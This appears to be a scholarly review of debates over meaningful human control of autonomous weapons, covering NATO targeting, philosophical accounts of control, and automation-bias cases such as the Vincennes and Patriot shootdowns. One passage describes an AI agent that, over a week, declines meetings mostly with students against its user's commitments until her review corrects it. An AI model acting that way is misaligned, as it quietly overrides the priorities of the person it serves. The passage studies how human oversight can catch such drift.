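A strict default is a sensible precaution, but it may be hard to negotiate. Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree on exceptions by consensus, so one government could hold up an exception for a missile defence that another depends on. The three roles may also need people in different places. An officer who can be held accountable for an attack may be too far away to notice that the weapon is about to hit an ambulance.

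### Control through the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, thinks the debate concentrates too much on the weapon. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* complains that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice. To find out how armed forces exercise control, Ekelhof attended targeting courses, observed exercises and spoke to more than 50 military practitioners. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, describes the process that NATO follows. Before it starts, the member states decide to intervene, set their political aims and approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences. The process then has six phases:

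1. **Objectives.** The commander of the joint force turns the political aims into military tasks and sets limits, including limits on harm to civilians.
2. **Target development.** Staff study how the enemy's systems work, which can take months. They check the intelligence and ask whether attacking each target would be lawful and useful. The commander then decides which targets go on a prioritised list.
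3. **Capabilities analysis.** Specialists choose a suitable weapon or non-lethal method for each target and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. **Decision and assignment.** The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to air, land, sea or special forces.
5. **Planning and execution.** The assigned force goes through similar steps in more detail, then finds, tracks and attacks the target. Nobody fires a weapon before this phase.
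6. **Assessment.** Staff work out what the attack achieved and whether it was lawful, and the commander can adjust the objectives accordingly.

In practice the phases overlap, and staff often return to earlier ones. Ekelhof mainly argues that people do much of the target selection in phase 2, before anyone has launched a weapon. She suggests that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90% of all targeting. A case study in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018) concerns an F-16 carrying satellite-guided bombs to a military compound. Horowitz and Scharre note that the pilot on a planned mission like this may carry out the strike without having chosen the target. If control required the pilot to choose the target, many ordinary air strikes would count as uncontrolled.

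This process might also be used to control autonomous weapons. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that weapons programmed to perform targeting tasks without direct human input could be lawful in many situations, provided the state follows similar steps and people decide when and how to use the weapons in the conditions at the time.

The munition in the radar example fits the process less well than the F-16 does. Staff would normally develop a particular radar as a target, but here they could approve only a type of radar and an area. The munition would select the specific radar in flight, after the lawyers and intelligence officers had finished their work. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the enemy might meanwhile move a mobile radar close to a school or hospital.

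Even so, people could have saved the ambulance crew at several points in the process. Intelligence staff could have identified the civilian transmitters in the area during phase 2. The specialists estimating civilian harm in phase 3 could have compared those transmitters with the target profile, and the commander could have refused approval in phase 4. A good assessment in phase 6 might at least have protected the next crew, although somebody might have had to visit the site to find out what the munition had hit.

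### Whose control is it?

Horowitz and Scharre argue that each person answers for their own part in an attack, such as choosing the target or releasing the weapon. They are replying to the objection that nobody controls an attack if dozens of people each control a small part of it. People may rely on their colleagues, but not blindly. A ship's crew works in much the same way, since the ship can be under control even though no sailor could run it alone.

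This reply works only if the separate contributions together amount to control. Where there is a gap in active responsibility, everyone can do their own job well while no one is assigned a vital check. A ship has a captain partly so that someone is responsible for noticing such omissions. Article 36 similarly argues that someone must have information about the aim, the weapon and its surroundings together to make an informed judgement. Roff and Moyes suggest that the person who most directly connects the parts of the system may bear the main accountability, though the organisations behind the weapon should also answer for their part.

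An army can therefore divide the work among many people as long as one of them brings the results together and has the authority to refuse. In the process Ekelhof describes, that person could be the commander who approves the target list. But approval means little if the commander does not understand the list, or if one entry covers every radar in 100 square kilometres.

The philosopher Scott Robbins thinks people debating weapons use the phrase "meaningful human control" too narrowly, to mean an operator's control over what a machine does. He says "meaningful" might describe the human, who needs suitable abilities or training, or the control, which must be more than pressing a button. It might also refer to the things that matter in life and that people should decide for themselves. The human could be a designer, an operator, a government or somebody affected by the machine's decisions.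 They could control the machine's training data, its inputs, its outputs or the settings in which anyone may use it.

Robbins does not claim to have found the true meaning of meaningful human control, and his list is too broad to guide an army. But it includes people whom the other accounts mostly treat as potential victims. When Robbins cycles through a city, he looks drivers in the eye to check that they have seen him, which he cannot do with a driverless car. The ambulance crew had the same problem, because they could not tell that their transmitter made them a target. An army can hardly publish its target profiles, since the enemy would use them to disguise its own radars, but it may be able to find out which transmitters local hospitals use.

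### Where the verdicts part

If nobody had compared the target profile with the ambulances' transmitters, Article 36, Sharkey, Horowitz and Scharre, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably all say that the strike lacked meaningful human control. They would disagree with one another if the army had been more careful. Suppose the engineers tested the profile against every transmitter known to be in the area, found no match, and told the commander, but the ambulance came from another district with different equipment. The table gives their probable verdicts on three versions of the attack.

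| | 100 square kilometres, two hours, no radio link | One known radar site, two square kilometres, ten minutes, no radio link | 100 square kilometres, two hours, but an operator sees a picture and must approve the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Not enough control: the area is too large and the time too long | Probably enough | Enough, if the operator has the time and information to judge |
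| Sharkey | Not enough | Not enough: nobody can stop the attack | Not enough: this is level 3 |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Probably enough | Enough | Enough |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Not enough | Possibly enough: the limits are tight | Not enough, unless states agree on an exception |

Ekelhof is missing from the table because she describes where people exercise control without saying how much is enough.

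The sharpest disagreement is between Sharkey on one side and Horowitz and Scharre on the other. Horowitz and Scharre would probably accept a well-tested munition that strikes with nobody watching, because they put more trust in what people learn before the launch. Sharkey would reject one that waits for an operator's approval, because he doubts that approving a computer's choice makes anyone think about it.

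The ambulance from another district is a good reason not to rely on preparation alone. No test against known transmitters could have revealed it, and an unexpected arrival is quite likely over two hours and 100 square kilometres. An operator with a clear picture might have recognised the ambulance, and a smaller area and shorter flight would have made it less likely to be there. So a person need not approve every strike, but a commander who launches an unsupervised weapon should limit the attack's area and duration enough to know what the weapon is likely to encounter.

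## Can a system be under human control when no one is operating it?

If a commander limits an unsupervised attack to a small area and a short time, people control it only through what they decided beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this can be enough. They reject the view that somebody must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens. But they think Roorda was too confident in NATO's targeting procedure, because an officer can follow a procedure without understanding the weapon. They use a theory of free will to explain what else control requires.

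### Guidance control

Compatibilists think people can be responsible for an action without having a special power to escape the causes that led to it, though some philosophers disagree. Two of the most influential compatibilists, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, consider the process that actually produced the action, not whether the person could have done something else. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012), a chapter of a book first published in 1998, they say as a first approximation that people have guidance control of an action when it comes from their "own, weakly reasons-responsive mechanism".

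A mechanism is whatever process leads to the action, such as careful thought, habit or an addict's craving. In their finished account, it has to be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that through it the person regularly recognises reasons, including some moral ones, and would act on them in at least some circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may see that they ought to go out and help a person lying in the street, but they are not to blame for staying indoors if fear overrides any reason to leave. A selfish neighbour who stays in to watch television is to blame, because they would have gone out for a good enough reason, such as a reward. A mechanism can therefore be responsive to reasons in this sense and still produce bad behaviour.

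The mechanism must also be the person's own. People make it their own by taking responsibility for it. This involves recognizing that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects, and having good evidence for both beliefs. Somebody who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they knowingly chose to rely on the coin. Victims of brainwashing have not taken responsibility for the desires someone else put into their heads, even if those desires respond well to reasons.

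None of this requires the power to do otherwise. In *Responsibility Control Omissions*, Fischer (1997) discusses Matthew, who rescues a drowning child. If Matthew had thought of walking away, overwhelming guilt would have made him rescue the child anyway, so he could not have done otherwise. But he deserves credit for the rescue, because he never considered walking away and the guilt played no part in what he did.

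If this is right, a commander does not lose control of a munition just because nobody can call it back. Control depends on whether the process leading to the strike would have changed if there had been a good reason to change it. Without a radio link, either the munition must respond to such reasons itself, or people must arrange the attack so that none are likely to arise after launch.

### Tracking and tracing

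Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act. For them, the system includes the weapon, its operators and the equipment that connects them. They adapt the two parts of guidance control into two conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition comes from the idea of responsiveness to reasons. It requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and equipment separate people from the results. The system must also respond to the relevant facts, since it can't spare children, for example, unless it can detect them.

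They take the word "tracking" from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. According to Nozick, you know something only if you would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Suppose someone turns on the Wimbledon final, sees Roger Federer win match point and switches off, believing that he is the champion. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing the previous year's final. Federer then wins the real match too. The viewer's belief is true but isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. A weapon likewise tracks the presence of children near a target only if it would detect them if they were there and would not report them if they weren't. *Meaningful human control* (2021), which derives engineering properties from the account, compares tracking to the way mercury in a thermometer follows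 the temperature of a room.

Good test results can hide a failure to track. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The munition in the radar example has the same fault, since it detects a kind of signal that usually, but not always, comes from a radar.

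*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) divides the tracking condition into world-tracking and reason-tracking. A weapon could do well at one and badly at the other. It might recognise every ambulance and attack them all, or it might be programmed to spare ambulances but have sensors that can't recognise them.

The tracing condition comes from the requirement that the mechanism be one's own. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must meet both of these requirements:

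- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and the role they occupy.

The same person has to meet both conditions but need not be acting at the moment of harm. Airliners have systems that swerve to avoid a collision, and in a split-second emergency pilots normally defer to them. A pilot should therefore find out before the flight, personally or through inspectors, whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who fails to check may be responsible for a collision they could no longer prevent when it happened. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers must not make such checks unduly difficult.

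They present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions but do not say that meeting both is enough. Later writers sometimes overlook this distinction. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the account to scientific research, takes it to mean that meaningful human control exists as long as both conditions apply to some of the people involved.

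### Five versions of the strike

In the original radar example, the munition fails the tracking condition because it would dive at any matching transmitter, even an ambulance's. Tracing may fail too if the understanding it requires is split between people, so that no one person has enough of it. The engineers might know how loosely the target profile fits but think the army is responsible for the consequences, while the commander accepts responsibility but believes that the munition can recognise a radar. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar split between programmers and commanders.

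Tracking can fail even when tracing holds. Suppose the commander has studied the tests, knows that the profile also fits some ambulances, and accepts that the families of anyone killed would be right to blame the person who ordered the attack. The commander wants to spare ambulances but gambles that none will come. Tracing now holds, so the commander can answer for any deaths, but an ambulance crew would be no safer.

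Tracing can also fail by itself. Suppose the engineers improve the munition until it reliably turns away from ambulances, and tests confirm this, but they still don't feel responsible for how anyone uses it. The commander has had no training with it, thinks it never makes mistakes, and regards whatever it hits as the machine's doing. The ambulance crew survive, but the munition is not under meaningful human control. If the enemy began using equipment that made the tests out of date, nobody would both understand the danger and feel obliged to act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want someone who does both, to prevent harm as well as to take the blame for it.

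Both conditions can hold when nobody is watching. The engineers narrow the profile and test it against the transmitters of every hospital in the region. The army closes the roads through the search area to other traffic, including ambulances. The commander has trained with the munition, knows what risk remains and accepts having to answer for it. The munition has no radio link, and no one sees the strike. Closing the roads helps satisfy the tracking condition as much as better sensors would, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow people to simplify the surroundings as well as improve the machine. For example, they suggest giving automated cars their own lanes if the cars can't deal safely with cyclists.

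Finally, suppose that the original munition can't attack until an operator presses a button. Like the button-presser Article 36 described, this operator sees only a light that comes on when the munition finds a match. They would press the button for an ambulance just as readily as for a radar, so their presence doesn't make the system more responsive to reasons or facts. They also don't know enough about the munition to satisfy the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system like this to a person acting under the influence of drugs or a phobia, whose mind causes what they do without rationally controlling it. On their account, people have more control over the unwatched munition in the closed-off area than over this one.

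### Near and distant reasons

The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons a system should respond to. They could be the operator's, or those of designers, lawmakers or officials. In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed ordering reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. Veluwenkamp quotes their example of a car that turns right. The driver's intention to leave the motorway might explain the turn, but so might a plan to get home, or a wish to go to bed early and do well at work the next day.

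Reasons close to the action are called proximal and more remote ones distal. Distal reasons are usually more general and formed earlier. They include plans and, further away, a society's laws and values. The labels depend on the order of the reasons, not their exact distance from the action. A vehicle on Mars might take 14 minutes to respond to a driver on Earth, but the driver's intention to steer round a crater would still be the most proximal reason for the turn.

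Most cars follow their drivers' immediate, or proximal, intentions very well, since they slow down when the driver brakes. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think meaningful human control also requires a car to follow people's wider plans. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot drove into a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. The car had followed his choice to leave the driving to it, but not his plan to arrive safely, because its sensors missed the lorry and it didn't detect that he wasn't ready to take over. They conclude that more automation can mean more human control if it makes the car better at following such plans. The strike on the ambulance can be described in the same way, since it carried out the operator's intention to launch but conflicted with the army's rule against attacking medical vehicles.

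For such conflicts, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple rule, which Kozlovski (2025) also discusses in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. The system should follow the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. They illustrate this with two invented drivers on a foggy night. Lucy is steering by hand towards a wreck that she can't see. Her car takes over and steers around it, because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to drive straight on. John sees the same wreck but wants to keep going. His car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to get home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not necessarily recommend such a car, and they accept that a different rule could give drivers' wishes more weight.

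Lucy would probably thank the car's designers, but John might fairly say that he had lost control of his car because it was responding to other people's reasons instead of his. A munition that ignored a commander's order to attack an ambulance would be under the lawmakers' control instead of the commander's. Most people would welcome that. But a rule that favors more distant reasons would also let a general's plan to continue an attack override an operator's last-second decision to break it off. A reason's distance doesn't determine its importance, so someone still has to decide which reasons should win.

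### Whose reasons count?

Veluwenkamp thinks "reasons" is ambiguous in this account. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, and a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because they wrongly believe it will rain has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. In the radar example, the commander's belief that only enemy radars are transmitting is part of a motivating reason to attack. The ambulance crew's presence is a normative reason not to attack, whether or not the commander knows about it.

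He argues that systems should track normative reasons. People under hypnosis and people with irresistible addictions also act on their beliefs and desires, so responding to those can't be what gives someone the control that responsibility requires. They lack the ability to act on good reasons. Both proximal and distal reasons can be either normative reasons or beliefs and desires, so engineers can still use the ordering from proximal to distal, but they should use good reasons in it rather than whatever people happen to intend.

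This leads to a problem about responsibility, which Veluwenkamp sets out as an argument:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else, the tracking condition can't play that part.
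4. So the account is incompatible with moral theories on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

Classical utilitarianism, one of these theories, tells me to visit my mother only because the visit would produce happiness, not because she is *my* mother. If the ambulance crew's lives give the same reason to the commander, the engineers and everyone else, a munition that responds to this reason isn't responding to any one of them in particular, so we can't use the munition's behaviour to find out who is responsible for it.

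Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would mean rejecting some widely held moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which belong to particular people, but would then lose the support of theories like Fischer and Ravizza's. Or they could use tracing instead of tracking to assign responsibility, which he finds most plausible. This seems sensible, since the tracing condition already concerns identifiable people.

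Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because of the military advantage. They say that both conditions for meaningful human control hold, because the weapon responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. But if tracking is only about good reasons, the weapon fails the tracking condition and is not under meaningful human control, although the commander got exactly what she wanted.

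Fischer and Ravizza's theory suggests a way to handle this. Like the selfish neighbour, the commander could have acted on good reasons but didn't. If she counts as part of the system, the system as a whole could respond to good reasons until she launched the weapon. After that, only the weapon was left, and it couldn't respond to them. This explains why she is fully to blame for the launch and why the people in the weapon's path were in such danger.

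Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) offer a different answer to Veluwenkamp in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They say that the relevant reasons belong to people through their roles. In their main example, an AI agent handles a researcher's correspondence. She must keep unpublished work confidential because her institution requires it, and she must make time for students because she supervises them. Even if everyone ultimately shares the reasons behind these duties, the duties are hers. They accept that their account only covers cases where someone has such a role.

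This limit hardly matters for weapons, because armies have plenty of roles. The commander has a duty to take precautions, and the engineers have a duty to test the target profile. But when the munition avoids an ambulance, it does what both duties require, so we can't tell from its behaviour whose reasons it is tracking. We would have to look at the roles themselves to find out who is responsible, which seems to concede much of Veluwenkamp's point.

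### When reasons do not settle the matter

Even if everyone agreed whose reasons count, those reasons might not favour one action. Kozlovski borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone has to choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the matter, and it usually wouldn't. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and thinks it is very common.

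He asks how an officer should respond to soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages. Officers have sometimes negotiated and sometimes carried out executions. The right response depends on many things, including the state of the unit and what the soldiers did, and several responses may be defensible. Software could give each consideration a number and calculate a best answer, but the numbers would be more precise than the considerations they represent.

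Telling a system to follow only normative reasons doesn't help, because the reasons that fail to settle a choice are often normative ones. Kozlovski also thinks that such a system could interfere too much. An automated car might rightly refuse if its user wanted to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge, but it is less clear whether it should refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino to bet their child's college fund. Veluwenkamp could reply that people's freedom to choose where they go is itself a normative reason. The designers could also exclude the choice of destination from what the car may judge. Neither answer resolves cases where the remaining good reasons support different actions.

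Kozlovski also objects to the ordering of reasons, because he thinks it requires a measure of proximity that may not exist. This is a little unfair, since Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only relative position matters, and things can be ordered without units. A better objection would be that two reasons may be equally distant. Justice and reconciliation are both general values, so the officer can't use the ordering to decide which should prevail.

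The same difficulty can arise with a weapon. Suppose an enemy radar stands beside a pumping station that supplies a town. Attacking the radar might cut off the town's water, but leaving it would endanger aircrews. If the reasons don't settle the question, tracking them doesn't require the munition to take one particular action. Engineers might decide the question in advance by setting a number in the targeting software, and the commander might never know.

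This makes tracing harder, because people can't properly accept responsibility for a choice they don't know someone has made. Kozlovski considers a doctor who uses software to decide which of two patients should receive an organ. The software recommends patient A, but the reasons would have supported either patient. If the doctor learns only that the software took A's age into account, she still can't explain to patient B why B did not get the organ. She would also need to know the trade-offs the designers built in. The software could decline to make a recommendation in such cases, but if they were common, it would be much less useful.

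He leaves a solution to later work but mentions two possibilities. One is to choose arbitrarily among more precise versions of the standard. The other comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that a person faced with such a choice can create a new reason for one option by committing to it. Chang's idea suits the radar by the pumping station, since the commander could decide before the launch whether to spare it, and the munition could then track that decision. Underdetermination therefore need not defeat the account, but it is a good reason for an identifiable person to make such choices openly beforehand.

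### Does tracking ask too much?

In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that the robotic weapons of the time would not be under meaningful human control if they could start attacks without supervision in unstructured surroundings. The philosopher Nathan Wood (*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, 2026) thinks this standard is too demanding, because no rule of international law requires a weapon to respond to reasons.

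Wood points out that we control many devices that can't respond to moral reasons. Suppose a colleague who becomes ill in the cold is coming to Wood's office for a meeting. That is a moral reason to turn up the heating, but a thermostat can't respond to it. If Wood forgets to change the setting, the colleague may suffer, yet the thermostat was still under Wood's control. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, though not where the bullets land, and uses that control with criminal negligence. On this view, the tracking condition wrongly treats using control well as part of having it.

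*Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (Ovenden, 2018) also questions the theory behind the account. It offers a counterexample to the claim that anyone who meets Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions is guiding their action. If the counterexample holds, a system could meet similar conditions without anyone guiding it.

Defenders can reply to Wood that the tracking condition applies to the whole system, which includes the person who sets the thermostat. The thermostat doesn't have to detect the colleague's illness as long as someone turns it up. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* likewise treats meaningful human control as a property of people and technology together, which have to stay responsive to moral reasons during design, training, deployment and review. That makes the condition much easier for present machines to meet, but an army could then excuse any weapon by pointing to a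 thoughtful person somewhere in the organisation. This is why the words "demonstrably and verifiably" are important. Researchers have begun looking for ways to measure control in cars. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for example, combines drivers' own reports with records of their behaviour.

The other half of Wood's objection is partly about words. Everyone agrees that the person firing into the air is to blame. Wood's usage is closer to ordinary speech, but it oddly implies that this person has meaningful human control over the gun. People who demand meaningful human control of weapons want more than that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals, but that claim is harder to defend if Veluwenkamp is right that only good reasons count.

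Baum and colleagues show how tracking might work when nobody can check every action. For example, a researcher's AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour, and approving each reply would defeat the purpose of having it. Before the agent starts, she writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, which states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to her. The agent tracks the agenda only if changing the agenda would change what the agent does. She later inspects its work and revises the agenda.

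In one example, an agent turns down meetings on a researcher's behalf for reasons that seem sensible each time, such as a full calendar. Over a week, most of the refusals go to students, because students tend to ask at short notice. Someone checking the refusals one by one might find nothing wrong, but the pattern conflicts with the researcher's commitment to her students. She can correct this the following week. If an army discovered in the same way that its system had targeted an ambulance crew, the crew would already be dead, so people planning attacks have to rely much more on tests and tight limits before launch.

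Wood's own proposal also depends on limits that people set beforehand. He imagines a weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this could keep it away from building sites, or use it on farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" if its users understand it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and narrow the possible results. He excludes weapons that go on learning in the field. In practice, this is close to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want. A commander who kept the munition away from ambulances and understood the remaining risk would probably satisfy all three. They would disagree about the commander who wanted to spare ambulances but gambled that none would come. Wood would probably say this commander had control but used it badly.

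He is more worried about "will-offloading" systems, to which people hand over their judgement. His main example is decision-support software, though he allows that design and training can make a difference. An officer who approves whatever the software recommends takes part in every strike but may have less control than one who launches an unmonitored munition within tight limits.

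## Can a person oversee a lethal decision made in seconds?

An officer who must approve every strike adds to human control only if they would refuse the wrong ones. To do that, they have to notice that a recommendation is odd, understand what the system has detected, judge whether an attack would be right, and intervene in time. Suppose the munition in the radar example sends back a picture and waits for approval. The operator has to notice that the vehicle doesn't look like a radar, realise that the munition is reacting only to a transmitter, recognise that the vehicle is an ambulance, and refuse. Most people could probably do this with a clear picture and a minute to look at it.

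Boredom mainly makes operators notice less. If the last 200 pictures all showed radars, the operator will probably look less carefully at the next one. A heavy workload has a similar effect, since nobody can study ten pictures at once, and it also tempts people to give the same answer every time. Speed harms understanding and judgement most. In five seconds an operator might spot a red cross on a roof, but couldn't ring a hospital to ask about its vehicles. Speed can also make it impossible to intervene in time, as when the crew supervising a ship's missile defences can't stop the current shot, only the next one.

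### Trusting a machine too much or too little

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to its human operators' problems instead of removing them. Designers bring in a machine because they think people are unreliable, then ask a person to watch it and take over when it fails. But even well-motivated people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. They also lose the skills they need in an emergency, because they no longer practise them. If the machine decides faster than a person can and uses more information, its supervisor can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

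*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews later experiments and finds that people become complacent about a machine when other tasks compete for their attention. It also examines automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, which can lead someone to act on bad advice or to miss a problem because no alarm went off. Both complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as beginners. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias can erode a user's ability to control a system meaningfully. Sharkey objects to letting people approve single recommendations because of the same tendency.

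People can also trust a machine too little. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for preferring one's own judgement despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable. A supervisor with this aversion would veto many sound attacks and might ignore a correct warning that a target was civilian.

### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a routine trip from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing about 290 people. The ship had the Aegis system, which tracks many aircraft at once by radar, but its captain made the decision to fire. The table takes its chronology from the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which combines the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Times are in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

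| Time | The airliner, according to the ship's data | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, just after take-off | An operator labels it unknown and assumed to be an enemy |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military code, and others label the aircraft an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
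| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 15 miles, 11,000 feet | The captain hears that the aircraft is descending and decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Two missiles leave the ship and hit the airliner |

The airliner climbed the whole time. Seven minutes and eight seconds passed between detection and impact. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats. When one of his guns jammed, the ship turned so sharply to aim another that books and equipment fell off the desks.

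The F-14 label probably came from a misdirected query. To identify an aircraft by querying its transponder, an operator had to set the query to a particular distance, and the setting didn't follow the aircraft as it moved. The operator left it near the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so the military code he saw may have come from a plane on the ground. The ship's main computer never linked that code to the airliner.

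A petty officer who was sure he was watching an F-14 began to call out that it was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. A Navy medical team thought that stress might have made him distort the data to fit what he expected. This is the "scenario fulfillment" that Arkin hoped machines would avoid. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed on the reports without checking the display in front of him. He explained that he "reacted to people", meaning colleagues he knew and had found reliable.

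So a person had to approve the attack, and two did. The regional commander agreed to it, provided the ship warned the aircraft first, and Rogers then turned the firing key. But headquarters had no time to verify the ship's report, so the commander's approval rested on the same mistake. An officer in the control room suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft harmless. His job was easier, because the aircraft wasn't heading for his ship and he wasn't in a gun battle.

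Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the reports of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they probably weren't, because an unidentified aircraft from an airfield that the military also used was flying straight at the ship and ignoring its warnings. If Crowe was right, reading the display correctly might not have saved the airliner, and the main fault would lie in earlier decisions, such as fighting gunboats beneath a civil air route. But the investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data.

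According to the investigation, Aegis displayed the aircraft's height, speed and code, but left people to decide what kind of aircraft it was. There is little sign that the crew distrusted Aegis; the officer whose advice mattered most didn't look at the display. Some writers nevertheless treat this as a case of people overruling a machine that was right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), for example, says that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification, which the investigation doesn't support.

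Even after the attack, Crowe at first wrongly told the public that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounted.

### The Patriot accidents

Automation bias fits two accidents in 2003 much better. During the invasion of Iraq, units operating the Patriot, an American air and missile defense system, shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and grew worse because the units habitually relied on automated settings.

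On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer. With about a minute to decide, they fired in what they took to be self-defence, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, summarised in 2004, found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the crew lacked communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace. The US Army had also trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course. On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

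The crew of the *Vincennes* had largely correct data but relied on each other's mistaken reports, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a wrong classification. Telling crews to trust their screens might therefore have saved the airliner, but not the Tornado. Both crews needed a second, independent source of information and someone with the time to consult it.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main dangers come from how people and machines interact, above all from over-reliance, rather than from the technology itself. The Patriot accidents only partly support this. The crew relied too much on the computer, but the computer's criteria were also bad, and someone could have corrected them before the war.

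### Experiments with aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment to measure how often people follow bad advice, which accidents can't show because nobody investigates all the decisions that turned out well. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by three features, such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, which the researchers attributed to either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

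Participants changed their answers 23% of the time when they received advice. When the advice came from the algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with moderate knowledge, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But many participants had good reason to take advice, because in the practice rounds they had classified only 2.65 of the five aircraft correctly on average, hardly better than guessing.

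In the newest experiment, in May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier pictures, where participants could check the algorithm's advice for themselves. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians.

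The 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all trials with algorithmic advice, including those where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as skill at the task, they estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, about twice the first figures.

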